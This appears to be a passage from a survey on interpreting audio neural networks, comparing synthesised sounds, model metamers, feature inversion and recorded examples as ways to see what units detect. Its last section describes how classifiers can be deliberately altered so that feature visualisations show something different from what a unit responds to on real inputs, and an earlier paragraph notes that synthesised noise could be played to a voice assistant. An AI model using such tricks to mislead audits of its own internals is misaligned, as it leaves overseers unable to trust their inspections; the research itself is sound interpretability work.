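Image researchers have since moved from GANs to diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from examples. To generate something new, the model starts from pure noise z_T and removes a little at each of T steps. Augustin, Neuhaus and Hein (2023), in *DiG-IN*, use a version in which each step is fully determined by the previous one:

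ẑ = ( z_t − √(1 − α_t) · ε ) / √α_t

z_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · ẑ + √(1 − α_{t−1}) · ε

Here ε is the model's estimate of the noise in z_t, which also depends on an encoded text description, and α_t rises towards 1 as the noise disappears. The first line estimates the clean result, and the second adds back a smaller amount of noise. No step is random, so the starting noise and the text encoding determine the finished picture, and gradients can pass back through the whole chain. Augustin and colleagues adjusted both the starting noise and the text encoding, with a separate encoding for every step. The intermediate results took too much memory to store, so their program recomputed them during backpropagation.

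Augustin and colleagues used this method to synthesise pictures for individual neurons. Other researchers had suspected that one neuron misled a classifier about fiddler crabs, and the pictures linked it to sand. Augustin and colleagues also searched for pictures on which two classifiers disagreed, and found that one classifier labelled plain waffles as "waffle iron". It made the same error on real photographs of waffles, so the diffusion model hadn't caused it.

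In *DEXTER*, Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues (2025) search for words instead. Their optimiser adjusts the input of a language model that fills the gaps in a sentence, and a diffusion model turns the completed sentence into a picture for the classifier. The gradient that reached the start of this chain was too small, so they added an intermediate task of predicting the words that had produced the strongest activations so far. The method gives the researcher a readable description as well as a picture. The disadvantage for sound is that many acoustic features, such as a particular roughness in a voice, have no common name.

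Suitable diffusion models for audio exist, including AudioLDM2, Stable Audio Open and Ace-Step. In *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering*, Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues (2026) found that a few layers in each of these three models controlled the instruments, voices, tempo, mood and genre of the music. But they adjusted the generators' own activations rather than using the generators to study another network. A brief search found no published work that uses a diffusion model to synthesise sounds for the units of an audio network.

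Such a search would have to adjust far more numbers than the GAN search did. *Direct Conditioning of Audio Diffusion Transformers on fMRI Reveals Cortical Contributions* (2026) uses brain scans to control the Stable Audio model, and reports that the model takes in text as 128 vectors of 768 numbers each. Those 98,304 numbers are as many as in about six seconds of waveform at Whisper's sampling rate, and the starting noise adds more. Few settings of the numbers correspond to any text, so the optimiser could find encodings that no description would produce and that the model never learned to turn into realistic sound. The penalty on the code would therefore matter more here than it did for the singing detector.

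### Synthesiser controls

A music synthesiser is also a function from a short list of numbers to a sound. In *Creative Text-to-Audio Generation via Synthesizer Programming*, Cherep, Singh and Shand (2024) searched for settings of a software synthesiser that would produce a two-second sound matching a text such as "chainsaw". The synthesiser had 78 controls and included two oscillators, a noise generator and several controls that shape the sound over time. They maximised the similarity between the text and the sound as measured by CLAP, a model trained to give matching texts and sounds similar vectors.

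The synthesiser was differentiable, but its gradients were too unstable to use, so Cherep and colleagues used an evolutionary method. In each of up to 300 rounds, the program tried a batch of settings, scored the resulting sounds and used the scores to choose the next batch.

Ten listeners each heard 60 sounds and picked the category of each from a list. They correctly identified 56.0% of the synthesiser's sounds, compared with 59.5% for AudioGen and 34.0% for AudioLDM, which are both neural generators. With so few listeners, the difference from AudioGen could easily be due to chance. The listeners also rated the synthesiser's sounds as more of an artistic interpretation and less of a realistic portrayal than those of either generator, so people can often recognise a sound even when it is only a rough sketch.

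To adapt this method to feature visualisation, a researcher would replace the similarity score with a unit's activation. The search needs no gradients, so the front end wouldn't have to be differentiable. Problems such as Whisper's limits on quiet sounds would also be less serious. The final settings would be easy to read because each has a name, such as pitch or attack time.

A synthesiser has no recordings to copy from, so it can't add a voice to hiss just because the two often occur together. But it also can't produce words, and Cherep and colleagues note that it suits brief, single sounds. They also warn against using synthesised sounds in high-stakes situations where someone has to identify them correctly, which would include many audits.

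More recent systems can work in the other direction, by finding synthesiser settings that imitate an existing clip. *AutoSynth* (2026) compares three such systems, starting from a clip generated by Stable Audio 3. A researcher could do the same with a clip from any of the searches described so far, and the settings would be a readable description of it. The researcher should run both the original clip and the imitation through the network, because the imitation may lose whatever activated the unit. Neither use of a synthesiser seems to have been tried on the units of an audio network.

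### Matching the statistics of real examples

In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) obtain realistic pictures without a generative model. They choose reference images, such as photographs of one class or the image patches that most activate a neuron. They then adjust a picture until its activations in several layers of the network have the same distribution as the references' activations.

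The method compares two distributions by sorting their values. Suppose a channel has the activations 5, 1 and 3 at three positions in the picture, and the references have 2, 0 and 4. The largest reference value becomes the target for the largest activation, the second largest for the second largest, and so on, which gives the targets 4, 0 and 2. The loss is the average squared difference, which is 1 here. If real photographs activate a channel strongly in only a few places, the optimiser can't lower the loss by repeating the same pattern everywhere.

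Grass often appears behind animals, so the reference images for an ear detector also activate grass channels. For hidden neurons, Görgün and colleagues therefore weight every activation by an estimate of how much it contributes to the target neuron.

On one widely used classifier, a separate image-text model recognised the intended class in 66.6% of their pictures, compared with 12.9% for MACO and 69.1% for real photographs. Participants in a 58-person study also found the pictures easier to understand than those from the other methods tested.

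For sound, the program could compare each channel's activations over time. This should discourage the 50 Hz buzz that the stride of wav2vec 2.0 may cause, unless the references also contain it. But sorting discards the order of events, so a word and a jumble of its sounds could have nearly the same distribution in a given channel. Only channels that respond to longer stretches of sound could distinguish them. The method similarly works less well on images with complex spatial arrangements. A brief search found no audio version.

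### How much of the result comes from the prior

Görgün and colleagues raise an objection similar to Krug and Stober's, that with a generative model it is unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which come from the generator. They think diffusion models are promising but, for this reason, need more research. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) makes the related point that in earlier work on images, different constraints on the search gave significantly different pictures.

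The objection threatens the main advantage of synthesised examples over recorded ones. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which examines how reliable feature visualisations are, lists hopes that researchers have expressed for the method, including that optimisation separates the causes of a network's behaviour from things that merely occur alongside them. The constraint behind the synthesised dumbbells was too weak to produce an arm, but a generator trained on photographs of people lifting weights could have added one by itself.

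A small example shows how this happens. Let h and v be the amounts of hiss and of voice in a clip, measured from their averages, and suppose that they have a correlation of ρ in the recordings. If both follow a normal distribution with variance 1, then apart from a constant

log p(h, v) = −(h² − 2ρhv + v²) / (2(1 − ρ²))

Suppose the unit responds only to hiss, so a = h. Maximising h + λ · log p(h, v) gives

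h = 1/λ, v = ρ/λ

With ρ = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the result contains 2 units of hiss and 1.6 of voice. The activation is 2 with or without the voice. The voice is there only because the prior assigns a low probability to hiss without it. A listener would probably conclude that the unit detects breathy speech.

If the researcher can separate the two sounds, removing the voice and measuring the activation again reveals the mistake. Otherwise, they can repeat the search with a different prior. Hiss and voices might be unrelated in recordings of rain and steam, so a prior trained on those recordings would have a ρ of 0 and the voice would disappear. Content that appears under several different priors is more likely to come from the network. The priors have to differ in what they tend to add, because two generators trained on speech would probably add the same voice.

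No one seems to have published this test for audio, but the supplement to *VITAL* reports a similar one for images. Görgün and colleagues mixed 5, 10 and then 20 pictures of other classes into their reference set. The share of results in which the separate image-text model recognised the intended class fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%, but the classifier under study still assigned more than 99.8% of the results to that class. A result can therefore contain a lot of content from the wrong references without the network's own output revealing it.

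The other check is to run the same search on a copy of the network with random weights. In the small example, a random network responds to w₁h + w₂v, where w₁ and w₂ are independent random numbers with the same spread and an average of zero, and the search gives

h = (w₁ + ρw₂)/λ, v = (ρw₁ + w₂)/λ

With ρ = 0.8, the amounts of hiss and voice correlate at about 0.98 across many random networks, even higher than in the recordings. If clips from the trained network and from random ones both sound like breathy speech, that similarity to speech isn't evidence about training.

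Random networks may have much weaker activations, in which case the same λ would keep their codes closer to zero. A fair comparison would adjust λ until the codes move about equally far in both cases. Listeners should then hear the clips without knowing which network they came from, and try to match each one to recordings that activate the trained unit. None of the audio studies reports such a control. Soomro and colleagues' test with a second classifier shows that the synthesised commands carry over to another trained network, but not how much of their resemblance to speech came from the decoder.

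## Sounds matched to a model's activations, and what listeners recognise

A generative prior makes synthesised sounds easier to recognise, but it can hide that a network responds just as strongly to unrecognisable sounds. To look for such sounds, researchers match activations instead of maximising them, as Chorowski and colleagues did when they rebuilt utterances. They start from noise and search for a sound that produces the same activations in one layer as a recording does. Any differences between the two sounds do not affect that layer's activations.

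The idea comes from colour research. Two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical because the eye responds to both the same way. Vision scientists call such lights metamers. Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019), in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*, synthesised "model metamers" for image and audio networks. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, repeated the work with more networks and larger listening tests.

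### Matching a whole layer

The search minimises

‖A − A′‖ / ‖A‖

Here A contains every activation of the chosen layer for the recording, and A′ contains the corresponding activations for the current sound. The value is 0 for a perfect match. As in activation maximisation, the gradient passes back to the waveform and the network's weights stay fixed.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and computes only their sum, x₁ + x₂. A recording with the values (3, 1) produces an activation of 4. A search that starts at (0.1, −0.1) has to raise the sum from 0 to 4. The gradient is the same for both inputs, so each rises by 2 and the search ends at (2.1, 1.9). This produces the same activation as (3, 1), both in this layer and in any later layer that depends on it.

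A match at one layer therefore carries over to all later layers and to the final decision. Earlier layers may still respond differently to the two sounds. Some networks have connections that skip layers and could carry a difference past the matched point, so Feather and colleagues matched these networks only where all the paths rejoin.

For audio, they started from random samples with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷, far too quiet to hear, so the optimiser must have added nearly all of any noise in the finished sound. They ran 24,000 steps, limiting the length of each step to 1 at first and halving the limit every 3,000 steps.

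The search had difficulty starting when the matched layer ended in a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The starting noise left many of the layer's activations at zero, where the slope is also zero. Feather and colleagues therefore set the ReLU's slope to 1 everywhere when they computed the gradient for that layer.

### The listening test

Feather and colleagues trained two convolutional networks to recognise the word in the middle of a two-second clip. CochResNet50 uses a 50-layer design from image recognition, and CochCNN9 has nine stages. Both take a cochleagram as input, which resembles a spectrogram but uses filters modelled on the inner ear.

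They chose 400 clips of clean speech, each with a different word in the middle, and synthesised metamers of every clip for a series of layers in both networks. They kept a metamer only if it passed two checks:

- Its activations had to match those of the recording better than chance on three measures: two kinds of correlation and a signal-to-noise ratio. To find out what chance would give, they compared a million random pairs of training clips.
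- The network had to give the metamer the same label as the recording, out of 793 words and a "null" label.

The signal-to-noise ratio compares the energy of the recording's activations with the energy of the mismatch:

SNR = 10 · log₁₀( Σ A² / Σ (A − A′)² )

If the mismatch has 1% of the energy, the ratio is 20 decibels. These checks matter because a failed search would also produce an unrecognisable sound.

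Twenty people did this experiment online. They typed the word they heard, and the program accepted only words from the list of 793, so guessing would be right about 0.1% of the time. Each person heard only one version of each clip, so they couldn't learn a word from the original recording and then recognise it in the metamer. Across all six audio experiments, Feather and colleagues excluded people who failed a headphone test, a short practice experiment or more than one of 16 easy check questions. The analysis included 120 of the 377 people who took the headphone test.

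On unaltered speech, these listeners did about as well as those in the 2019 laboratory experiment, who identified 86% of the words. For most of the models in the study, metamers from early layers were fully recognisable and resembled the original. For both word recognisers, human recognition fell markedly in the late layers, while the network's recognition stayed high. Metamers from the late layers sounded like noise. The gap between listeners and networks was statistically significant, as was its growth with depth (P < 0.0001 for both).

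This is much stronger evidence than the clarity ratings that Soomro and colleagues collected, because nobody told the listeners which word to expect. But the test measures only word recognition, so someone who hears a voice in a clip but can't make out the word scores the same as someone who hears only hiss.

The two networks were also alike in being convolutional and trained on the same task with labelled words, whereas wav2vec 2.0 is mostly a transformer and learned without labels. Feather and colleagues tested four image networks trained without labels, and people could barely recognise the metamers from their late layers either. Labels are therefore unlikely to be the cause of the problem, though the evidence for speech is indirect.

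### Other networks as listeners

Feather and colleagues also tested each network's metamers on the other audio networks in the study, 17 in all, including variants trained differently. Networks and people tended to fail on metamers from the same layers. The correlation between the average human score for each layer and the average score of the other networks was at least 0.86 for both sound and images.

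They concluded that much of what a late layer ignores is specific to that network. If the word-recognition networks had all ignored the same things, each would have recognised the others' metamers, even those that people could not. Metamers from the standard CochResNet50 transferred better, however, than those from its image counterpart, possibly because all the audio networks share the cochleagram.

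Other networks could therefore serve as a quick screen before a listening test. However, the correlation doesn't show that they can predict which individual clips a person will understand. Each data point is an average for a whole layer, and both people and networks do worse on sounds matched to deeper layers, which is enough to produce a high correlation.

People might also be idiosyncratic, so metamers synthesised for one person's brain might be unrecognisable to others. Nobody can test this, because it requires access to all of the brain's responses and connections. Feather and colleagues reply that changes to training and design made the networks considerably less idiosyncratic, so idiosyncrasy isn't inevitable in a recognition system.

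### Adversarial training and reduced aliasing

One of these changes was adversarial training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on each clip x with the correct word y. Adversarial training first looks for the small change δ that increases the error most, and then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered clip:

min over θ of the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(x + δ, y; θ) ]

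The constant ε limits the size of the change. Feather and colleagues added the changes to either the waveform or the cochleagram and tested each version with 20 listeners.

| Where the changes were added | Networks with more recognisable metamers | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 4 of 5 | above 0.33 in those four |
| Cochleagram | 4 of 4 | above 0.84 |

The effect size, partial eta squared, is the share of the variation in scores associated with the type of training after accounting for other factors. It doesn't measure how many more words people recognised. The one failure was a CochResNet50 trained with changes to the waveform, for which the effect size was only 0.015. Training with random changes of the same size did not bring the same benefit, so the network has to train on the changes that mislead it most. Even after adversarial training, many metamers from late layers remained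 unrecognisable.

Across the 17 audio networks, resistance to adversarial examples correlated with how recognisable the metamers were (0.63), but this came mainly from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. Among the adversarially trained networks, there was no obvious relationship. A developer's report that a speech model resists adversarial attacks is therefore not enough to conclude that people would recognise its metamers.

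The other change was to reduce aliasing, in which high frequencies reappear as false low ones. A layer that keeps only every second value can represent only half the range of frequencies, so it should filter out the higher ones first.

Suppose a recording has the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and the layer keeps only the first and third. A search that starts from zeros changes only those two and ends at 1, 0, 1, 0, which contains a strong oscillation at the highest possible frequency. If the layer averages each pair of neighbours, the gradient is the same for all four values and the search ends at 1, 1, 1, 1.

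In the 2023 study, Feather and colleagues tested this on AlexNet, an image classifier. They compared two versions, one with filters before each reduction in resolution and one with a first stage that imitates the visual cortex. The two were equally resistant to adversarial examples, but people recognised far more metamers from the filtered version (effect size above 0.79). The gain was large in the middle layers and small in the last ones. The strides in wav2vec 2.0 also discard values, along the time axis, so filters might weaken the buzzes that these strides may add to synthesised sounds.

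Both remedies change the network, so neither helps a researcher who has to examine an existing model. A retrained copy might give clearer sounds, but they would show what the copy responds to rather than what the original does.

### Rebuilding the input with a second network

Researchers can also find out what a layer has kept by training a second network to rebuild the input from its activations. Mishra, Sturm and Dixon (2018), in *Understanding a Deep Machine Listening Model through Feature Inversion*, did this for a singing detector with the same kind of input as the one in the GAN search. For each of its eight layers they trained a separate network G, called a feature inverter, on about 100,000 excerpts of pop music. Apart from a penalty on G's weights, training minimised

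‖x − G(h)‖² + ‖Θ(x) − Θ(G(h))‖²

In this formula, x is the original spectrogram, h is the layer's activations, and Θ gives the activations of the detector's last convolutional layer. The first term measures the error in the reconstructed spectrogram, and the second measures how much the detector's activations for the reconstruction differ from those for the original. Once trained, an inverter needs only one forward pass per excerpt, while generating a metamer takes thousands of gradient steps.

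When several inputs produce the same activations, an inverter tends to return their average. Suppose a layer registers a drum hit but not which of two equally likely moments it came at. Predicting a full-strength hit at one moment gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, or 1 on average. Predicting a half-strength hit at both moments always gives an error of 0.5. The inverter therefore learns to produce two faint hits, even if no recording contains such a pair. A metamer search instead returns one sound with the right activations, however strange that sound is.

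Mishra and colleagues found that the first two layers preserved almost everything. Reconstructions from the last convolutional layer were blurred but usually kept the harmonics and the approximate timing. The next stages compress the excerpt severely, first to 4,928 numbers and then to 256, and reconstructions from those 256 numbers had clearly larger errors. The inverter recovered neither the harmonics nor the timing of notes from the 64 numbers in the last hidden layer.

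A difference in frequency remained at that layer. In many cases, the reconstruction had its energy at high frequencies if someone was singing and at low frequencies if not. Mishra and colleagues took this to mean that the layer had learned the decision. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the detector uses high frequencies to decide. If the layer kept only whether someone was singing, the best an inverter could do would be to return the average excerpt of each kind, and songs may have more high-frequency energy, on average, while someone is singing.

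The inverter also depends on the music it was trained on. In six of the eight layers, the error was larger for songs from a second collection. An inverter trained on music will tend to fill gaps with something musical, so its output won't show that hiss could have produced the same activations. Mishra and colleagues judged the results as pictures and left the conversion to sound for later work.

### Matching several networks at once

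If late metamers are unrecognisable because of one network's peculiarities, matching several networks at once should make them easier to recognise. In the earlier example, any pair of inputs with x₁ + x₂ = 4 matched the recording (3, 1) at the first layer. Suppose a second network computes x₁ + 3x₂, which is 6 for that recording. Only (3, 1) satisfies both conditions, so an input that matches both networks must be the original.

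In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025) matched one picture to the activations of several image classifiers in turn, switching every ten steps, for 40,000 steps in all. Sets of convolutional networks produced natural-looking, recognisable pictures even from late layers. Other networks recognised about 42% of late-layer pictures on average, compared with below 20% in most earlier experiments.

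The transformers did worse. Sets of ordinary vision transformers gave pictures that were neither natural nor recognisable, and adversarially trained ones gave natural pictures that other networks often misclassified. This fits the vaguer pictures that Zhu and Cangelosi got from a vision transformer, but is only weak evidence about audio models. Lukas and colleagues judged recognisability with other networks and used image-quality measures, but did not test human recognition. A human experiment would be useful because other networks often misclassified the natural-looking pictures.

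A researcher could match one waveform to both Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 in the same way, which would show what the two models have in common. But for someone who wants to understand Whisper alone, the second model acts as a prior that removes the sounds only Whisper responds to.

### Metamers without a trained network

Lostanlen and Han (2024), in *Musical Metamerism with Time-Frequency Scattering*, match recordings to a fixed computation with no learned weights. It first filters the sound into bands evenly spaced in musical pitch and takes the magnitude in each:

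U₁(t, λ) = |x ∗ ψ_λ|(t)

Here x is the sound, ψ_λ is a filter centred on frequency λ, and ∗ means that the filter slides along the sound. A second set of filters then measures how quickly these magnitudes change over time and across pitch:

U₂(t, λ, α, β) = |U₁ ∗ ψ_α ∗ ψ_β|(t, λ)

The rate α would capture a tremolo, for example, and the scale β would capture the spacing of harmonics. The program then averages both results over a duration T and a pitch interval F. The search starts from noise with roughly the same spectrum as the recording and changes the waveform by gradient descent.

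The researcher decides what the computation ignores, unlike in a trained network. With T at half a second and F at a semitone, the computation is largely insensitive to smaller shifts in time and pitch, so the search should change the exact timing and pitch of notes but preserve the broader pattern. Because the researcher knows in advance which differences should appear, this is a useful check on the search procedure.

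Lostanlen and Han use the term "musical metamers" for pieces that sound similar although their waveforms differ. They report no listening test, so it is still unknown whether people hear their results that way. They plan to use them in experiments on how people recognise familiar music. In work on speech, Feather and colleagues found that matching auditory statistics averaged over time did not produce recognisable words, although there is considerable evidence that people use such statistics when they listen. An unrecognisable metamer therefore shows only that what the model measures isn't enough for people to recognise the word, not that they make no use of it.

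### Recognisable or faithful

A unit in a late layer of a speech recogniser might respond strongly to a recording of "million". A metamer matched to that layer gives every unit in it, including this one, nearly the same activation as the recording does, but may sound like noise. If activation maximisation on the same unit also returns noise, the search may still have worked, and the noise shows that the unit doesn't need a recognisable word.

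A researcher who restricts the search to speech might get a clear "million" and conclude that the unit detects the word. The clip shows that the word activates the unit, but not that noise can activate it too. Making a result more pleasant to listen to can therefore make it a less accurate picture of what the network responds to.

For this reason, Feather and colleagues left out hand-written penalties and learned priors, except in one experiment on AlexNet, where they added a smoothness penalty and a limit on pixel values. People recognised more of the metamers made with these penalties than without them, but fewer than those from an adversarially trained AlexNet with no penalty. The penalties also tended to make the match worse. With the strongest smoothing, only 2 of 400 pictures matched to the first layer still passed the checks. Feather and colleagues add that it isn't obvious which penalty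 to use for audio.

A noisy result may still misrepresent what the unit responds to, because the search may have stopped at a poor local maximum. A researcher can at least compare the activation it produces with the highest activations that real recordings produce. If the noise activates the unit much less, the researcher can learn little about the unit from it.

One objection is that such noise may be unlike any sound the model receives in use. Feather and colleagues partly accept this. Large networks have so many weights that training produces one of many functions that fit the data, so two systems can respond alike to natural sounds but differently to others. Networks trained to recognise speech, judge pitch or locate sounds often behave like people on natural recordings. If a unit responds to "million" in every recording anyone will play to the model, its response to strange noise may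 make no practical difference, and a prior trained on speech would give a more useful description.

Feather and colleagues conclude that the mismatch isn't inevitable, since ordinary changes to training and design reduced it. But making networks generally better at handling unusual inputs may not remove it. Among 26 image networks, those that handled distorted or unusual pictures better did not have more recognisable metamers (correlations of −0.16 and −0.17, neither significant).

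The objection matters more when outsiders can choose the model's inputs. A recogniser that only transcribes a company's own meetings is unlikely to encounter a synthesised noise by chance. But a public voice assistant accepts sound from anyone, so someone with access to the model's weights could run the same search and play the resulting noise to the assistant.

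## Synthesised sounds compared with recorded examples

The main alternative to synthesising a sound is to look through a collection of recordings for the ones that activate a unit most. This is also a maximisation, but over a fixed set D of clips:

x* = arg max a(x), for x in D

To find recorded examples that activate a unit, a researcher passes every clip in a collection through the model, notes the unit's highest activation in each, and listens to the top ten or twenty clips. This requires no gradients, vocoder or noise suppression, and a single pass through the collection gives results for every unit in the model. Synthesising sounds takes far more work, so it is only worthwhile if people learn something from the results that they could not learn from recordings.

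### What recorded examples have shown

In Jasper, a convolutional speech recogniser, the 20 half-second clips that most activate a feature in a shallow layer tend to share a phoneme. Deeper features respond to longer words and parts of words. For many shallow features, more than 90% of the top clips also come from speakers of one gender, which is much less common in the deep layers. If half of all the clips came from men, 19 or more of 20 random clips would share a gender only about once in 25,000 tries, so the pattern isn't due to chance. But 20 recordings of men saying "o" can't show whether the feature responds to the vowel, the low pitch or both. Averaging the activation for each phoneme over many speakers before ranking the phonemes removes most of the speaker's influence, and doesn't require synthesis.

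*Interpreting OpenAI's Whisper*, a post from the summer 2023 cohort of SERI MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes a search through 10,000 two-second clips for those that most activated each unit. The author listened to the top clips for the first 50 units in one encoder layer of Whisper tiny, after making each clip louder around the moment of highest activation. The author labelled 40 of these units and left ten unlabelled. Most of the labels were phonemes such as "m" or "p", but two were "noise" and one was "microphone turning on". The post mentions no second listener, so we don't know how many of the labels another person would have chosen.

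Focusing on the moment of highest activation makes sense only if the unit responds to sound near that moment, and attention can in principle bring in information from anywhere in the clip. In Whisper tiny's encoder, however, attention was mostly local. When each position could attend only to the 75 positions (1.5 seconds) on either side, the transcript still contained much of the original sentence.

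The author also listened to clips with lower activations. One unit seemed to respond to a single phoneme, but across the whole range it responded to "sh", "ch" and "j". Another responded to both "c" and "g". Plain activation maximisation would probably miss the weaker sounds. An optimiser could aim for a moderate activation c by minimising (a(x) − c)², but a slightly weakened version of the strongest sound would also reach that target. With recordings, the researcher can find the weaker sounds by listening to clips with lower activations.

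The post acknowledges that relying on recorded examples may bias the features towards the dataset, and suggests optimisation as future work. The 10,000 clips total about 5.6 hours. A sound that occurs once every hundred hours would occur about 6,800 times in Whisper's training data, but would probably be missing from the clips.

Nobody can listen to examples for every unit in a large model. *AND* (2024) introduces Audio Network Dissection, which automatically describes each neuron in words, based on the clips that activate it most. For the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, 22,612 of 55,346 neurons received a description containing the word "loud", and their top clips did have larger waveforms on average. This confirms that the descriptions fit the clips, but not that loudness activates the neurons, because the descriptions and the measurements come from the same clips. The word also does little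 to distinguish neurons, since it appears in 41% of the descriptions.

Testing a description on new recordings is stricter. *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification* (Das and Hitzler, 2026) does this for two small networks that classify musical genres and instruments. A program searched for combinations of tags, such as "noisy and soft", that separated clips with high activations from clips with low ones. A description passed the first test if at least half of the new clips matching it drove the neuron above 60% of its maximum. Descriptions that passed were then tested on further clips, where matching sounds had to activate the neuron significantly more than other sounds did. Only 7 of 32 neurons passed both tests in the genre network, and 9 of 32 in the instrument network. These pass rates are rough because the first test used ten clips per neuron.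 The networks were also an easy case, because the tags came from the same 57 acoustic measurements that the networks took as input.

### Neurons and features that track a category

Instead of starting from a unit and describing its clips, a researcher can start from labelled clips and look for units that prefer one label. Kawamura and colleagues did this for a transformer trained on audio without labels, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons. For each neuron they computed P_c, the share of clips in class c for which its activation was above zero, and then the entropy

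H = −Σ_c q_c · log q_c, where q_c = P_c / Σⱼ Pⱼ

Suppose a neuron is active for 60% of coughs, 30% of barks and 10% of rain clips. Its entropy is 0.90, compared with 1.10 for a neuron equally active for all three. A neuron active for only 6%, 3% and 1% of the clips would also have an entropy of 0.90, so the researchers first discarded the least active neurons. They then kept the 1% or 2% with the lowest entropy and selected the ones most often active for a class.

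They found such neurons for nearly every class in eight datasets of speech, music and everyday sounds, averaging about 102 per class. A network of the same design trained with labels averaged about 55 per class and had none for about half the classes in one speech dataset.

The neurons for "train" in one dataset overlapped more with another dataset's neurons for "wind" than with its neurons for "train". Kawamura and colleagues suggest that recordings of trains often contain wind. The neurons for "cough" overlapped most with those for "dog", perhaps because some coughs sound like barks. In both cases, the label on the recordings would have poorly described what the neurons detect.

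Aparin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to search for features in HuBERT, a speech model that learns without transcripts, and in the encoder of Whisper small. They trained the autoencoders on about 2,800 hours of speech, music and other sounds. Some features had clear meanings. One in HuBERT responded to the beginning of speech and another to the end, and both models had features for laughter. The researchers found no reliable single feature for breathing or animal sounds.

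If features are real properties of the model, training the autoencoder again from different random weights should find most of them again. To test this, Aparin and colleagues compared features from two training runs by their overlap, the number of inputs that activated both features divided by the number that activated at least one. Their summary states that more than half of the features remained consistent. For HuBERT this depends on the layer:

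| HuBERT layer | Features found again, out of 6,144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 419 | 7% |
| 4 | 1,768 | 29% |
| 7 | 2,930 | 48% |
| 10 | 4,295 | 70% |
| 12 | 3,164 | 51% |

A researcher who synthesises a sound for a layer 1 feature is probably studying a feature that a second autoencoder would not contain. Training the autoencoder again and keeping only the features that reappear would avoid much wasted listening.

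The summary also gives 19 to 27% as the share of features that have to be removed to erase a concept. Both figures come from one experiment with recordings of people reading English letters aloud, but they measure different things. Removing 1,152 features, or 19%, almost erased the model's ability to distinguish the vowel "A", while the other vowels remained recognisable until more than 27% had been removed. Erasing information about a speaker's accent took about 2,000 features. Because even one vowel is spread over more than a thousand features, a sound synthesised for any one of these features can illustrate only a small part of the information the model encodes about the vowel or the accent.

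Automatic descriptions worked less well for speech. A captioning program trained mostly on music and everyday sounds described a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

### Whether synthesised examples help people predict a unit

These studies show that recordings can reveal a lot, but they don't compare recordings with synthesised examples. The direct comparisons used images. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested how well people could predict what activates channels in GoogLeNet, an image classifier. Participants saw reference images for a channel, usually nine that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. These were either synthesised with the method of *Feature Visualization* or chosen from real photographs. Participants then chose which of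 two new photographs would also activate the channel strongly.

In the first experiment, ten people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthesised references and 92% with photographs. Without references they scored close to 50%, the rate expected from guessing. They also gave correct answers about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 people repeated the comparison and found no significant difference between experts and laypeople. Photographs still helped more than synthesised images for channels chosen because their synthesised images looked especially clear.

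One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage because the new images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network treats natural inputs. This is reasonable, since many results in interpretability research concern natural inputs, but it would not satisfy someone looking for unusual inputs that trigger a unit. The task was also fairly easy, because the two new photographs came from opposite ends of the channel's range.

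Synthesised images might do better when people have to tell a cause from something that only accompanies it. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 323 people recruited online. The researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two versions by covering part of it with a square, once where this reduced the activation most and once where it reduced the activation least. Participants had to choose the version that still activated the channel more.

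| Experiment | Synthesised references | Photographs | No references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues, first experiment | 82% | 92% | near 50% |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, full set of references | 72% | 91% | not tested |
| Borowski and colleagues, second experiment, one reference | 65% | 73% | not tested |
| Zimmermann and colleagues, covered photographs | 67% | 66–67% | 60% |

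Reference images helped a little, but it made no significant difference whether they were synthesised, photographed, mixed or blurred everywhere except one patch. A participant who always chose the version that left the main object visible would have scored 63%. Two of the researchers took the test and did only slightly better than the participants.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large advantage for synthesised images, even in the task where they were supposed to have one. It doesn't rule out a small advantage, because each kind of reference had only about 900 answers. If the answers were independent, an experiment of that size would usually detect a difference of about six percentage points but often miss a smaller one. Zimmermann and colleagues also point out that a square of fixed size can't cover a feature precisely. Both studies used one network and one way of synthesising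 images, so newer methods might do better.

### Misleading visualisations

A synthesised example can also be wrong about how a unit treats real inputs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues show this by altering image classifiers on purpose. Suppose F is a unit that responds to feathers and D is one that responds to doughnuts. They add a small classifier whose output E is 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image, and build a new unit A:

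A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

The constant k is large enough for the ReLU to set one of the two terms to zero. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F. For a synthesised image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while feature visualisation produces a doughnut. Applying this change to every unit in the last layer of GoogLeNet reduced its accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

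A second method needs no classifier, because synthesised images usually activate a unit much more than any photograph does. Suppose photographs never raise a unit's activation above 10, while the optimiser raises it to 50. An added component that stays at zero up to 10 and then rises steeply doesn't change the response to photographs, but it dominates the optimisation once the activation passes 10. Geirhos and colleagues used this method to make the synthesised images for all 512 units in one layer nearly identical, without changing the network's accuracy.

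Neither method requires the input to be an image, so both should work on audio models, though this is an inference. A built-in classifier could probably tell recordings apart from sounds optimised from white noise easily, but it would have a harder task if the search started from a recording or used a generative model. Recorded examples avoid the problem because the altered unit responds normally to recordings.

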